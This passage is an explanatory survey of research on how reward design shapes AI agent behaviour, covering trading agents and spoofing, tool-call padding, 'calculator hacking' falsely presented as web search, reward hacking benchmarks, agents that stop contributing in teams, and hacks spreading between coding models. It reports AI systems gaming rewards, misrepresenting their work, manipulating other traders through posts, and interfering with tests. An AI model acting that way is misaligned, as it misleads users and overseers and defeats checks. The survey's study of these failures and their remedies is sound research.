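Language models are already trained before they are given a trading task, so testing one shows how it responds to an ordinary instruction. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,680 simulated sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a trader. Once a minute during each 12-minute session, the model saw the order book and its own orders and trades, and replied with new orders.

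In some sessions, the model had to buy 40 lots (a lot is a fixed number of units) as cheaply as possible. In others, it had to act as a market maker while holding no more than 30 lots in either direction. In many sessions, prices moved towards the side with fewer orders, so a large misleading order could have been useful. Software looked for several spoofing patterns, such as a large order that the model cancelled within three minutes, almost unfilled, after trading on the other side.

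Neither model triggered a spoofing alert in any session. The only alerts came from market making, when a model's new order traded against one of its own waiting orders. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions without any controls and in 2 of 30 when its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku did it in 3 of 240. These trades had the same form as wash trades, but the task didn't reward volume. The models probably failed to check their new orders against their old ones.

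The result is reassuring about these two models with these instructions, but it provides little evidence about what they would do after training on trading profits, as in Byrd's experiment. Nandi and colleagues tested one wording of each prompt, turned off the models' extended reasoning, and gave them only 12 decisions per session. A model that had never spoofed before would have had little chance to learn that spoofing was profitable.

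Trading agents can also manipulate other traders through posts written by a language model. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes an agent trained to trade shares and choose the mood of social media posts, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model, Llama 3.2, wrote the posts, and another simulated trader bought or sold according to their mood. The agent was rewarded for the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and it learned to increase this by manipulating the mood of its posts. This supports the broader claim that an agent rewarded for profit will use whatever influence it has over other traders, but the misleading signals were posts rather than orders.

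### How realistic are the simulated victims?

Spoofing works only if other traders react to the false order, so the results depend heavily on how researchers program those reactions. In Byrd's 2022 simulated market, all but the fastest of the traders that watched the order book lost an average of about $757,000 each per day while the unrestricted agent was trading. Most of that money went to other simulated traders rather than to the agent. Despite their losses, the traders watching the book kept using the same rule, whereas a real firm would have changed its strategy or stopped trading. The agent would probably profit less in a real market, where its opponents could learn.

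Real trading algorithms have this weakness, since Kenny's orders on PHLX misled one used by a market-making firm. García Arenas also cites a survey by the Dutch financial regulator, which found that the balance of orders was one of the main inputs to trading algorithms. The simulations can't establish how strongly today's traders would react to an agent's orders, or how soon they would stop reacting.

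Simulations can also differ in how strongly prices react to displayed orders. Nandi and colleagues estimated from Nasdaq data how prices follow the balance of buy and sell orders in the book, and their estimate implied that larger displays should move prices more. They then tested this in ABIDES, a simulator whose traders react according to their own rules. A display equal to the normal quantity at the best price moved the price by 0.46 half-spreads within five seconds, and one six times as large moved it by 0.53. If real traders behave like those in ABIDES, a spoofer gains little by making an order much larger, and models that assume otherwise exaggerate the reward for doing so. The Nasdaq data came from five stocks on a single day in 2012, so they can't establish which result is closer to today's markets.

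Using language models as the other traders wouldn't necessarily solve this. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put them in a market experiment well known for producing price bubbles among human participants. The models used less varied strategies than people do and didn't reliably produce large bubbles. Researchers who simulate a market with such traders might therefore underestimate how far a false signal can spread among people.

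### Would a reward for quoting lead to spoofing?

These studies rewarded agents for trading well or instructed them to do so, usually by making a profit. None of them paid an agent for each quote it posted. Byrd's 2022 agent posted misleading bids even though it paid a small charge for every message. The closest case is Nandi and colleagues' market-making task, which required both buy and sell quotes but didn't pay for them.

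The difference matters because the two rewards favour different orders. A spoofer needs other traders to notice its order and change their behaviour. An agent paid only for quoting needs the order to qualify and remain unfilled, and gains nothing from misleading anyone. If an exchange paid the same amount for any bid within five cents of the best one, an agent that wanted only the payment would bid $9.95 rather than $10.00 in the example at the start of this section, because a seller would be less likely to reach it. Such a bid would also be less misleading. In the ABIDES test, a display of twice the normal quantity moved the price by 0.49 half-spreads when placed one price step from the best price, but by only 0.16 when placed five steps away.

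If an exchange pays more for large quotes near the current price, as Polymarket does, an agent that also keeps its trading profits could earn a reward on the same large order it uses to mislead others. In García Arenas's model, a payment for displayed quantity would make a large buy order more attractive to a maker that needs to sell. But it would also make a large sell order more attractive, and that order directly helps the maker sell. Whether the payment would increase manipulation depends on which effect is stronger, and this could vary with the maker's inventory and the state of the order book.

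## What do language-model agents do when tool calls earn reward?

None of the trading agents earned anything just for posting an order, but researchers have trained language models with rewards for individual tool calls. The chemistry experiment by Dariani and colleagues is the cleanest of these tests because they changed only the reward between versions of the model. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model by current standards with about 7 billion parameters, on questions that needed two to six tool calls, 3.15 on average. They tested every version on the same 200 questions.

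### Rewarding the right calls and ignoring the rest

One version earned a reward for recall, which is the share of the necessary calls that the model made. Three others earned a reward based on F1, which also depends on precision, the share of the model's calls that were necessary. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × correct calls ÷ (calls made + calls needed).

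For a question that needs three calls, the scores work out as follows.

| Calls the model makes | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 right and 1 unnecessary | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 3 right and 15 unnecessary | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Recall is the same in the last three rows, so a reward for recall doesn't favor stopping at three calls. The next table compares the version trained on recall with one trained on F1. Both rewards depended on the inputs to each call as well as the choice of tool.

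| | Trained on recall | Trained on F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per question | 18.33 | 3.06 |
| Calls to a tool it had already used | 49.6% | 1.1% |
| Recall of the necessary tools | 98% | 90% |
| Precision | 20% | 94% |
| Questions that ended without an answer | 97% | 0% |

Before training, the model had 86% recall and 85% precision, so it learned to pad with extra calls during training. The version trained on recall found more of the necessary tools than any other version, but it nearly always reached its call limit before answering. Many of its repeated calls may have been attempts to find the right inputs, since trying the same tool again could raise its reward and carried no penalty.

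F1 gives a model less incentive to guess than recall does. Suppose a model is considering one more call, and p is the probability that the call is necessary and hasn't been made yet. Under recall, the call is worth making whenever p is above zero. Under F1, it is worth making only if p is greater than half the current F1. A model that has made two of the three necessary calls and no others has an F1 of 0.8, so its next call has to be more than 40% likely to be right.

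Because of this restraint, the model trained on F1 left out about a tenth of the necessary tools. When Dariani and colleagues had the model imitate worked examples before the same training, recall rose to 95% and precision to 96%.

Higher scores for tool calls didn't always come with better answers. The F1 reward doesn't depend on the answer, and adding it after the worked examples affected the three tested models differently.

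| Model | Correct answers after worked examples | After further training on F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 64.0% |

The Llama model's F1 for tool choice rose by about a point, but it answered 11 fewer of the 200 questions correctly. That drop is small enough that some of it may be chance.

Rewarding the answer as well didn't help, because the check required each value returned by a tool to appear in the answer exactly. Only 57% of numerical values passed, although the model reported 92% of them to within 1%, so good answers often lost reward because of rounding.

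F1 also requires a list of the correct tool calls for every question. Someone who asks an agent to research an unfamiliar topic has no such list. If a list includes only one good route, F1 counts every other route as padding.

### Searching and then ignoring the results

A model can also make the right tool call and ignore the results, which Ma and colleagues call tool-call hacking. A model that can answer without searching can do this easily, because a search followed by a correct answer looks the same whether or not the model used the results.

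Their first piece of evidence concerns how an agent divides its calls among its tools. They measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 when an agent uses all its tools equally and 0 when it uses only one. If pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools, then

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log K.

Researchers retrained DeepResearcher, an existing research agent, after adding a third tool to its web search and web browser. They rewarded it only for the format of its output and the correctness of its answers. The entropy of its tool use fell during training, and the finished agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser. If the rest went to the third tool, the entropy was about 0.22, on a scale where 1 means equal use of all three tools.

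The falling entropy shows that the agent came to rely on one tool, but it doesn't show that the agent ignored the results. Web search might have been the best tool for most of the questions, and an agent that spread its calls evenly could still ignore everything it received. It is more suspicious that the agent rarely opened the pages it found, because search returns only short extracts.

Ma and colleagues got more direct evidence by replacing the text a tool returned with the single word "content" and leaving the surrounding structure in place. DeepResearcher often carried on as though it had found what it was looking for. The agent trained with their own method, Proof-of-Use, noted that the result was unhelpful and tried another tool. The researchers report that this contrast was consistent, but they give only one example and don't say how often each agent failed.

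### How Proof-of-Use rewards evidence

Proof-of-Use makes the agent state what it is relying on, and then tests part of that statement:

1. The system gives every returned passage an identifier.
2. After each tool call, the agent has to say whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the passages that helped.
3. The agent gets +1 for a step if the format is valid, the citations match the verdict and the identifiers exist. Otherwise it gets −1. The citation reward is the average over all such steps.
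4. The system picks one correctly cited step at random and alters the evidence. If the agent called the result helpful, the system replaces the cited passages with unrelated text. If the agent called it unhelpful, the system inserts an invented passage that appears relevant.
5. It then measures how far the agent's verdict moves in the expected direction. If the probability of "helpful" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 after the cited passages disappear, the agent earns 0.7.
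6. A separate model scores how well the cited evidence supports the final answer. This score makes up most of the answer reward at first, and correctness gradually replaces it as the agent improves.

The total reward is the average of the citation, alteration and answer rewards. Late in training, the answer reward depends almost entirely on correctness. An agent that then answers correctly from memory earns nothing for citations or alteration, so its total is at most 1/3. If it searches first, cites a passage properly and earns 0.7 on the alteration test, the same answer brings a total of 0.9. A wrong answer after that search would still bring about 0.57, more than the correct answer from memory. The method therefore gives the agent a reason to search even when it already knows the answer, although that may suit a designer who wants every answer to have a source.

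Across seven sets of questions, a model judged an average of 67% of Proof-of-Use's answers correct, compared with 60% for the retrained DeepResearcher, which had the same tools. The improvement ranged from 4 to 11 percentage points, but was smaller, between 0.6 and 7.6 points, on a measure of how many words an answer shared with the reference answer. Adding an irrelevant tool also lowered Proof-of-Use's score less. When Ma and colleagues did this in a biomedical test, Proof-of-Use fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original two-tool DeepResearcher fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

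The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the rewards, because Proof-of-Use began by imitating examples written by GPT-5. Imitation alone can't explain the result, since a version trained only that way averaged 42%. But Ma and colleagues don't report a version that imitated the examples and then trained on format and correctness alone, so it's uncertain how much the new rewards contributed.

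They did vary parts of the method, though they show these results as training curves without final scores. Altering the evidence at two steps instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result. Holding the balance between support and correctness constant slowed early learning and lowered the final level. Removing the reward for supported answers made training unstable and often caused it to collapse.

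### Can citations become decoration too?

Without another check, an agent could earn the full citation reward in step 3 by calling every result helpful and citing any passage that exists. The alteration test makes this harder. The agent can't prepare for the test, because the system chooses the step after the attempt is over, and an agent that says "helpful" regardless of the content earns nothing from the test.

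But the test measures only the verdict, while the definition of tool-call hacking also covers the later reasoning and the answer. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the agent finds a passage that gives the year as 1932. If the system replaces the passage with a recipe, an agent that can recognise relevant text will change its verdict and earn the reward, but it might answer 1932 from memory in both cases. A more revealing test would change the year in the passage to 1934 and check whether the answer also changed.

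The score for supported answers doesn't show whether the agent relied on the evidence either, because the agent can choose an answer first and then look for a passage that agrees with it. The citation still helps readers check the answer, but a passage chosen this way doesn't correct the agent when it misremembers.

The agent earns more reward if it becomes more likely to call a result helpful after the system inserts an invented passage that is relevant but possibly false. This trains it to notice relevance but could also make it too trusting of plausible falsehoods. The question scores don't measure whether it becomes too trusting.

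### Paying for searches only when the result is right

A simpler remedy is a gated reward, given for an intermediate act only if the final result is correct. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested one in *OPENREWARD* on a 7-billion-parameter model that judged which of two long answers was better. The model could first search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature.

They compared their gated reward with two alternatives. In the simplified version shown in the table, a correct decision earns 1 and choosing a suitable search tool earns another 0.5.

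| Decision | Suitable search | Outcome only | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the outcome-only reward, the model stopped searching before it decided, and its accuracy fell noticeably. With the ungated reward, it searched too much, both during and after training. The gated reward avoided both problems, and doubling the weight on tool use made no statistically significant difference. Hu and colleagues don't give the number of searches, so the size of these effects is hard to judge.

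In the outcome-only experiment, the model could be right half the time by guessing, so many of its early successes probably involved no useful search. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier point that outcome-only rewards strengthen needless calls when successful attempts happen to include them.

The gate matters most on questions that are too hard for the model. If all five of its attempts are wrong, the ungated reward still gives higher scores to those with more suitable searches, so training reinforces searches that did not lead to a correct answer. Under the gated reward, all five attempts score zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

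However, gating doesn't remove the incentive to add decorative searches. If a model decides by tossing a coin, adding suitable searches that it ignores raises its average reward by 0.5 without the gate and by 0.25 with it. As the model becomes more accurate, the gated reward for useless searches rises towards the ungated one, because more of its decisions are right anyway.

Searching was worth encouraging in this task. The finished model chose the better answer 91% of the time on questions like those it had trained on, compared with 68% for a model trained on the same data without search. But the task suits search unusually well, because Hu and colleagues made each pair of answers by giving a language model a source document for one and withholding it for the other. Looking things up was therefore a good way to tell the two answers apart.

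### Repeating a test to impress the judge

A longer task gives an agent more chances to earn intermediate rewards and more ways to fake them. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix software and do other work through typed commands. Each agent first wrote a plan, which language models translated into stages with precise conditions for success, written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Ordinary programs checked some of these conditions, and a language model judged the rest.

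A stage might require the agent to try a fix, test it and try again if it failed. An agent could run the same test several times without improving the fix, and the judge might accept this as repeated effort.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues responded with a reward for individual steps that is either 0 or −1. Because the agent can never gain from this reward, it has no reason to add steps to collect it. Programs apply the penalty to a fixed list of acts:

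- running the same command for the third time in a row;
- running the same command again within a stage when nothing has changed;
- commands that do nothing or only wait;
- commands or scripts that only print fixed text;
- a turn that contains reasoning but no action, unless it is the last.

The step penalty works alongside rewards for the stage and for the whole task. The combined reward for a step is as follows.

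| Whole task | Stage | Ordinary step | Penalised step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Passes | 1.5 | −1 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fails | Passes | −0.8 | −1 |
| Fails | Fails | −1.2 | −1.2 |

An ordinary step in a successful attempt always earns more than any step in a failed one, so an agent can't make up for failure by passing stages. This is a softer version of OpenReward's gate. When every attempt at a task fails, only the stage rewards and penalties distinguish the attempts, so an agent that misleads the judge has the most influence on training in these cases. When some attempts succeed but fewer than 75% do, training uses only the outcome.

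Researchers tested the penalties by training a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 rounds with and without them, then measuring how many real software problems it solved in the SWE-Bench Verified test set.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 44.0% |
| Trained without step penalties | 49.4% |
| Trained with step penalties | 56.0% |

Trained without the penalties, the model repeated commands 66.8% more often than it had before training and made 18.7% more tool calls than the version trained with penalties. It still solved more problems than the untrained model, so the other rewards were useful even though the model exploited them.

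The version with penalties showed almost none of the listed behaviour. It may still have faked effort in other ways, because the measurement used the same list as the penalties. For example, an agent might avoid detection by running a slightly different test each time or making a trivial edit between runs. The higher success rate is better evidence that the penalties led to more useful work.

The rules can also punish sensible acts, such as waiting for a server to start or rerunning an unreliable test to see whether a failure was a fluke. These cases may be too rare to matter, but each new rule against faking creates more of them.

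### Padding the reasoning itself

Agents can pad their work with text as well as tool calls. Wang, Friedland and colleagues found that, in the version without step penalties, empty commands filled the model's working text and lengthened its responses but contributed little to the solution. They penalize turns without action to stop agents from inflating the step count with reasoning alone.

How a reward combines the scores for separate steps affects how much padding can earn. If a reward adds 0.1 for every correct line of reasoning, ten true but pointless restatements earn an extra 1. Averaging the scores removes the gain from length itself, but easy steps can still offset a bad one. Under the averaged citation reward in Proof-of-Use, an agent with one good citation and one bad one scores 0, and adding two more searches with easy citations raises its score to 0.5. If the reward were the lowest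 score for any step, extra steps could never raise it, but a single misjudged step would give a good attempt a low reward. Potential-based shaping rewards changes in estimated progress, so steps that leave the estimate unchanged overall earn nothing.

### Do the strongest models behave this way?

All these controlled comparisons used small models. Dariani and colleagues trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the Proof-of-Use and OpenReward experiments used 7-billion-parameter models, and the test of step penalties used a 9-billion-parameter model. Wang, Friedland and colleagues also applied their full method to models with 27 billion and 304 billion parameters, and both models' results improved, but they do not report training either model without the penalties.

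Some of the findings should carry over because they follow from the rewards. If extra calls carry no penalty and might earn reward, a model of any size scores higher by making them, and a stronger model should be at least as good at discovering this. The figure of 18 calls is less likely to carry over because it comes from a model that had no other training on the task and a reward that ignored the answer. Developers of leading models combine many rewards, usually including one for the result. DeepResearcher's reliance on a single tool may also reflect how hard it is for a small model to learn what each tool is for.

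Researchers have directly observed decorative tool use in widely used models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser to do arithmetic and presented this as a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and in December 2025 OpenAI researchers traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Among leading models, this is the closest known parallel to the chemistry experiment, though it was an accident rather than a controlled test.

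The behaviour persisted at a low rate in later versions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 ChatGPT responses by GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 by GPT-5.4. The rate must have been higher among responses that used the browser, since these figures include responses that didn't. Another model made these estimates by reading each response and the reasoning behind it, so they would miss cases that the reasoning didn't reveal.

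Calculator hacking might also pass an alteration test. If someone changed the number that the browser returned, the model's answer might change too, because the model was using the result, even though it falsely claimed to have looked something up. Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4's use on past conversations to predict how common the behaviour would be. Their estimate of 1.7 per 100,000 was about a twentieth of the real rate, and they attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real settings.

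Broader tests suggest that reinforcement learning makes capable models more likely to exploit flaws in a task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every leading model tested did so, with the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. It also reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained mainly by reinforcement learning, exploited flaws in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its underlying model but learned mostly from examples. Their training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

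These tests mostly catch models doing too little rather than too much. In one case in the benchmark, an honest solution took about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them in two. The task rewarded a correct output, so the model had no reason to make extra calls. Its shortcut suggests that a capable model rewarded for each call would look for the easiest calls that count, which may be harder to recognise than the repeated commands that Wang, Friedland and colleagues penalised.

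## What happens when agents are rewarded for contributing to shared work?

When several agents produce one result, a designer can often judge the result but not how much each agent contributed. If every agent earns the same reward for a good result, an agent can do nothing and still receive it. Rewarding each agent for its visible contributions instead lets it earn the reward by appearing to work.

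*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) illustrates the temptation to do nothing with a six-person team that shares its gains equally. A member who works five extra hours bears the whole burden but receives only a sixth of the benefit. If a member puts in extra effort worth c and adds v to the value of the joint result, each of the n members receives v/n. The team gains whenever v is greater than c, but the member who does the work gains only when v is greater than nc. In the six-person team, effort worth 5 has to add more than 30 before a selfish member would put it in.

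Language models can behave like this without being trained to. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), models contributed to a common pool that had to reach a target. Most gave less when more of the other players were copies of Grok 4.20, which gave generously. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did no harm by this, because they stopped contributing once the pool had reached its target. GPT-5.6 Luna, however, gave less from the start, while the pool was still short.

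Agents in training need a different explanation, because effort doesn't normally reduce their reward. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs in which a Thinker wrote reasoning notes and a Solver gave the answer. A shared reward gives both the same score. Suppose the Solver answers 60% of questions correctly whatever the Thinker writes. Blank notes and careful notes earn the Thinker the same average reward, so training doesn't consistently favor careful ones. In some pairings the Solver did better alone, so a shared reward could reinforce notes that made the answer worse.

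### The agent that stopped contributing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that one agent in a pair can stop contributing during training. They studied ReMA, an existing method for training two agents to solve mathematical problems together. The agents take turns, with a planner deciding what to do next and a reasoner carrying it out. Both are the same model with different instructions. The training algorithm gives every turn the same credit, based on the final answer.

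One problem was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The word has two Es and two Ls, so the correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The trained planner overlooked the second E and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner sent a blank reply and then copied the wrong answer. In a pair trained with Zhang and colleagues' own method, the planner asked which letters were repeated, and the reasoner found both.

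Blank replies are easy to spot, but a reply that merely summarises the planner's work looks like a contribution. The researchers therefore measured each message's influence on the next one. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text, and they blocked its attention to one message at a time. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next message with and without the block, using a measure called KL divergence:

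influence = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is a probability with the message visible and q is the same probability with it hidden. Suppose the model gives 1,260 a probability of 90% and 2,520 a probability of 10% when it can see the reasoner's message, and 50% each when it can't. The influence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If hiding the message changes nothing, the influence is zero.

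Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training with ReMA, the reasoner's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. The next table gives accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 problems.

| Pair of agents | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| Trained with ReMA and told not to give trivial replies | 75.6% |
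| Trained with the new method | 78.4% |

With the instruction against trivial replies, the pair scored only 0.6 points higher than the untrained pair and 1.2 points higher than the pair trained with ReMA alone. Those gains are three and six questions, so they could be due to chance. The reasoner's influence also stayed lower than before training, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that it still relied on shortcuts. An agent can obey such an instruction by writing more text that its partner doesn't need.

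### Why training favoured short conversations

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the training formula, which divides the credit for each attempt by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a six-turn attempt both succeed with the same total credit, each turn in the shorter one gets three times as much. Attempts with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter in the first 20 rounds of training, so training reinforced those replies more strongly when the answer was right.

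The same division should penalise each turn more in a short failed attempt than in a long one. Zhang and colleagues say that the shorter of two failures receives the smaller penalty, but this doesn't follow from their formula. The bias therefore favours lazy replies only if short attempts succeed often enough, as they might when the planner can solve most questions by itself.

The new method makes three changes:

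- It stops dividing the credit by the number of turns.
- It adds a small reward for influence on the next message, averaged over similar messages from different attempts so that the result depends less on wording.
- It lets the reasoner discard its earlier replies and start again. A restart earns a reward if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

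The table shows the results when the researchers left out one change at a time. Each figure is the average accuracy on four sets of math problems for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two agents, ReMA | 41.0% |
| One agent alone | 46.2% |
| Two agents, full new method | 50.0% |
| Without the influence reward | 43.6% |
| Still dividing credit by turns | 45.0% |
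| Without restarts | 47.2% |

A pair that still had the turn bias or lacked the influence reward did worse than a single agent. However, one of the four sets has only 30 problems, so two more correct answers there would raise the average by 1.7 points. The new method also began with imitation of examples that GPT-4o helped write, which may explain part of the improvement.

An agent can influence its partner without being useful. In the ELLIPSE example, the planner's mistake strongly influenced the reasoner and led to the wrong answer. The method limits this danger by giving influence only a small weight alongside the reward for the final answer. A larger weight could encourage an agent to write whatever most changes its partner's next message.

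Zhang and colleagues also tried having a separate model score each turn. Training collapsed after about 30 rounds. They blame reward hacking, although they don't describe what the agents did to raise their scores.

### Messages that nobody uses

An agent can send many messages without affecting what other agents do. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where the messages change what another agent does. A count of messages can't establish either, because an agent could send the same word a thousand times.

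In their experiment, two agents learned to play a simple game. In each round, both saw a new, random table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then chose their actions at the same time. Lowe and colleagues measured how well an agent's message m predicted its own action a:

speaker consistency = Σ p(a, m) log[p(a, m)/(p(a)p(m))].

The score is zero if the messages reveal nothing about the sender's actions. The agents scored well above zero, which suggested they had learned to announce their plans. The researchers then trained another pair but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so neither agent could learn anything from the real messages.

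| Training | Speaker consistency |
|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 0.202 |
| Random replacements delivered | 0.198 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 |

The agents' messages correlated with their actions because each agent used one neural network to choose both. The network's internal calculations already sorted situations by the action the agent would take, so even an untrained message output picked up some of that pattern. When agents used separate networks for messages and actions, the correlation almost disappeared.

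To test whether an agent was listening, the researchers changed the message it received and checked whether its action changed. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89.3% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. The messages contained some information, but the payoff table already helped each agent predict what the other would do.

Lowe and colleagues recommend swapping messages rather than just removing them. A neural network may perform badly without messages because it has never had to work without them, even if the messages were useless. The same caution applies to blocking a language model's attention, as Zhang and colleagues did. A team's overall score may also be inconclusive. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), which tested models that exchange internal data instead of text, found that similar overall effects can hide components that work in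 opposite directions.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives three requirements for useful communication. The format must preserve the information needed for the joint decision, the sender must select the relevant evidence, and the recipient must use it correctly. An agent rewarded for sending messages receives the reward even when none of these requirements is met.

Useless messages can also appear without such a reward. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), any agent could write to any other. With minimal guidance, teams of the strongest model, Sol, wrote 3.4 times as much as teams of the weakest, Luna. With communication, Sol teams' results did not clearly change, and Luna teams scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that already received each worker's results.

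### Ten agents with the same idea

Agents can also do honest work that adds little because their partners would have given the same answer. A standard formula estimates how many independent opinions a group is worth:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the size of the group and ρ is the average correlation between its members' answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.56 to 0.85 for language models in debates, compared with 0.02 to 0.35 in published data on human groups. Ten agents are then worth between 1.2 and 1.7 independent ones, while ten people are worth between 2.4 and 8.5.

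The study explicitly doesn't claim that the models were loafing, but a system that rewarded each contribution would still reward ten agents for the work of fewer than two. Checking for blank or copied replies wouldn't reveal this.

### Paying for every report

*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulated the downside of rewarding repeated contributions. Each world had 60 possible contracts on questions such as whether someone would release a dataset by a certain day. A monitor looked for evidence and posted reports, traders set prices, and a reviewer decided the outcome of each contract.

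Each contract had three independent sources on average, and for each source the monitor found, there were about two repeats from other outlets. A monitor that found everything could post about nine reports, only three of which contained new information. Paying per report would triple its income if it also posted the six copies. Chen and colleagues compared paying per report with paying only for new evidence.

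With payment for new evidence, the reviewer settled an average of 0.80 contracts per world incorrectly. With payment per report, the average was about 2.2, and the result was worse in 34 of 40 worlds. The reason lies in the formula for the chance of a wrong settlement:

chance of error = a × exp(−(r/ρ + γE)).

Here a measures how ambiguous the contract is, E is the amount of independent evidence, and r is the review effort left after dealing with repeats. The constants ρ and γ set how much review effort and evidence reduce the chance of error. This ρ is not the correlation above. If a is 0.2, γ is zero and repeats reduce r/ρ from 2 to 1, the chance of error rises from 2.7% to 7.4%.

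Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect largely follows from their assumptions that repeats take up the reviewer's time and that less time leads to more errors. They also assumed that whoever pays the monitor can tell a repeat from new evidence, which may be the hardest part in practice.

The market's overall score rose only slightly, from 2.62 to 2.71, when the monitor was rewarded for new evidence. The score combined the accuracy of final prices with a deduction of 0.5 for each wrong settlement. Fewer wrong settlements should have added about 0.7 on their own, so the price-accuracy part must have fallen by about 0.6.

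A smaller test used two language models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5, to read the news and forecast 180 contracts in six worlds, with and without the repeats. The repeats barely affected their forecasts. Sonnet's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, worsened from 0.139 to 0.145, and Haiku's improved from 0.151 to 0.150. Neither model chose whether to post a repeat, so the test doesn't show whether a Claude model would do so for money.

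How the monitor was paid may have affected how much traders gained from using the stronger model. When the monitor earned money only for new evidence, traders represented by Sonnet made 12.5 ± 2.6 more than those represented by Haiku, in the simulation's units of profit. When it was paid per report, the advantage was 2.9 ± 3.9, a range that includes zero. If repeated reports reduce the advantage, they don't seem to do it by making Sonnet's forecasts much worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the timing of repeats or the way forecasts led to trades might matter, but they didn't isolate the cause. The comparison used only six worlds, so a reliable estimate would need a larger test.

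### When one agent's shortcut spreads

Shared work also lets agents copy one another's shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave small models background knowledge about weaknesses in an automatic programming test, then rewarded them for passing it. The models learned to pass by interfering with the test instead of solving the problem.

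The researchers then gave other models some of a cheating agent's submissions to different problems, with a note that these submissions had passed the test. They counted a new submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed test and failed a stricter one. The table shows hacks as a share of submissions when the cheating agent was a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Model that saw the examples | Three examples | Ten examples |
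|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These models received no further training, so they learned the trick from the examples alone. Agents that had received only the background knowledge or only the reward training passed on almost no hacks. Low rates didn't always last. After seeing ten examples, GPT-5.5 submitted a hack in about a quarter of the cases where it had failed a problem and could try again.

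*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that cheating spreads easily among agents and can emerge spontaneously in teams. It suggests that agents may treat a teammate's cheat as a group norm, especially if the record shows that the cheat was accepted.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues worked out when hacks will keep spreading through copying. Suppose a small share x of the team's passing submissions are hacks, and each agent sees k passing submissions before writing its own, so its chance of seeing a hack is about kx. If it copies a hack it sees with probability θ and otherwise solves problems honestly at rate u, the share of hacks among the next agent's passing submissions is about kθx/u. Hacks therefore become more common when kθ/u exceeds 1. If agents see five submissions and have a 10% chance of copying a hack they see, the share doubles at first when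 they solve 25% of problems honestly, but shrinks when they solve 80%.

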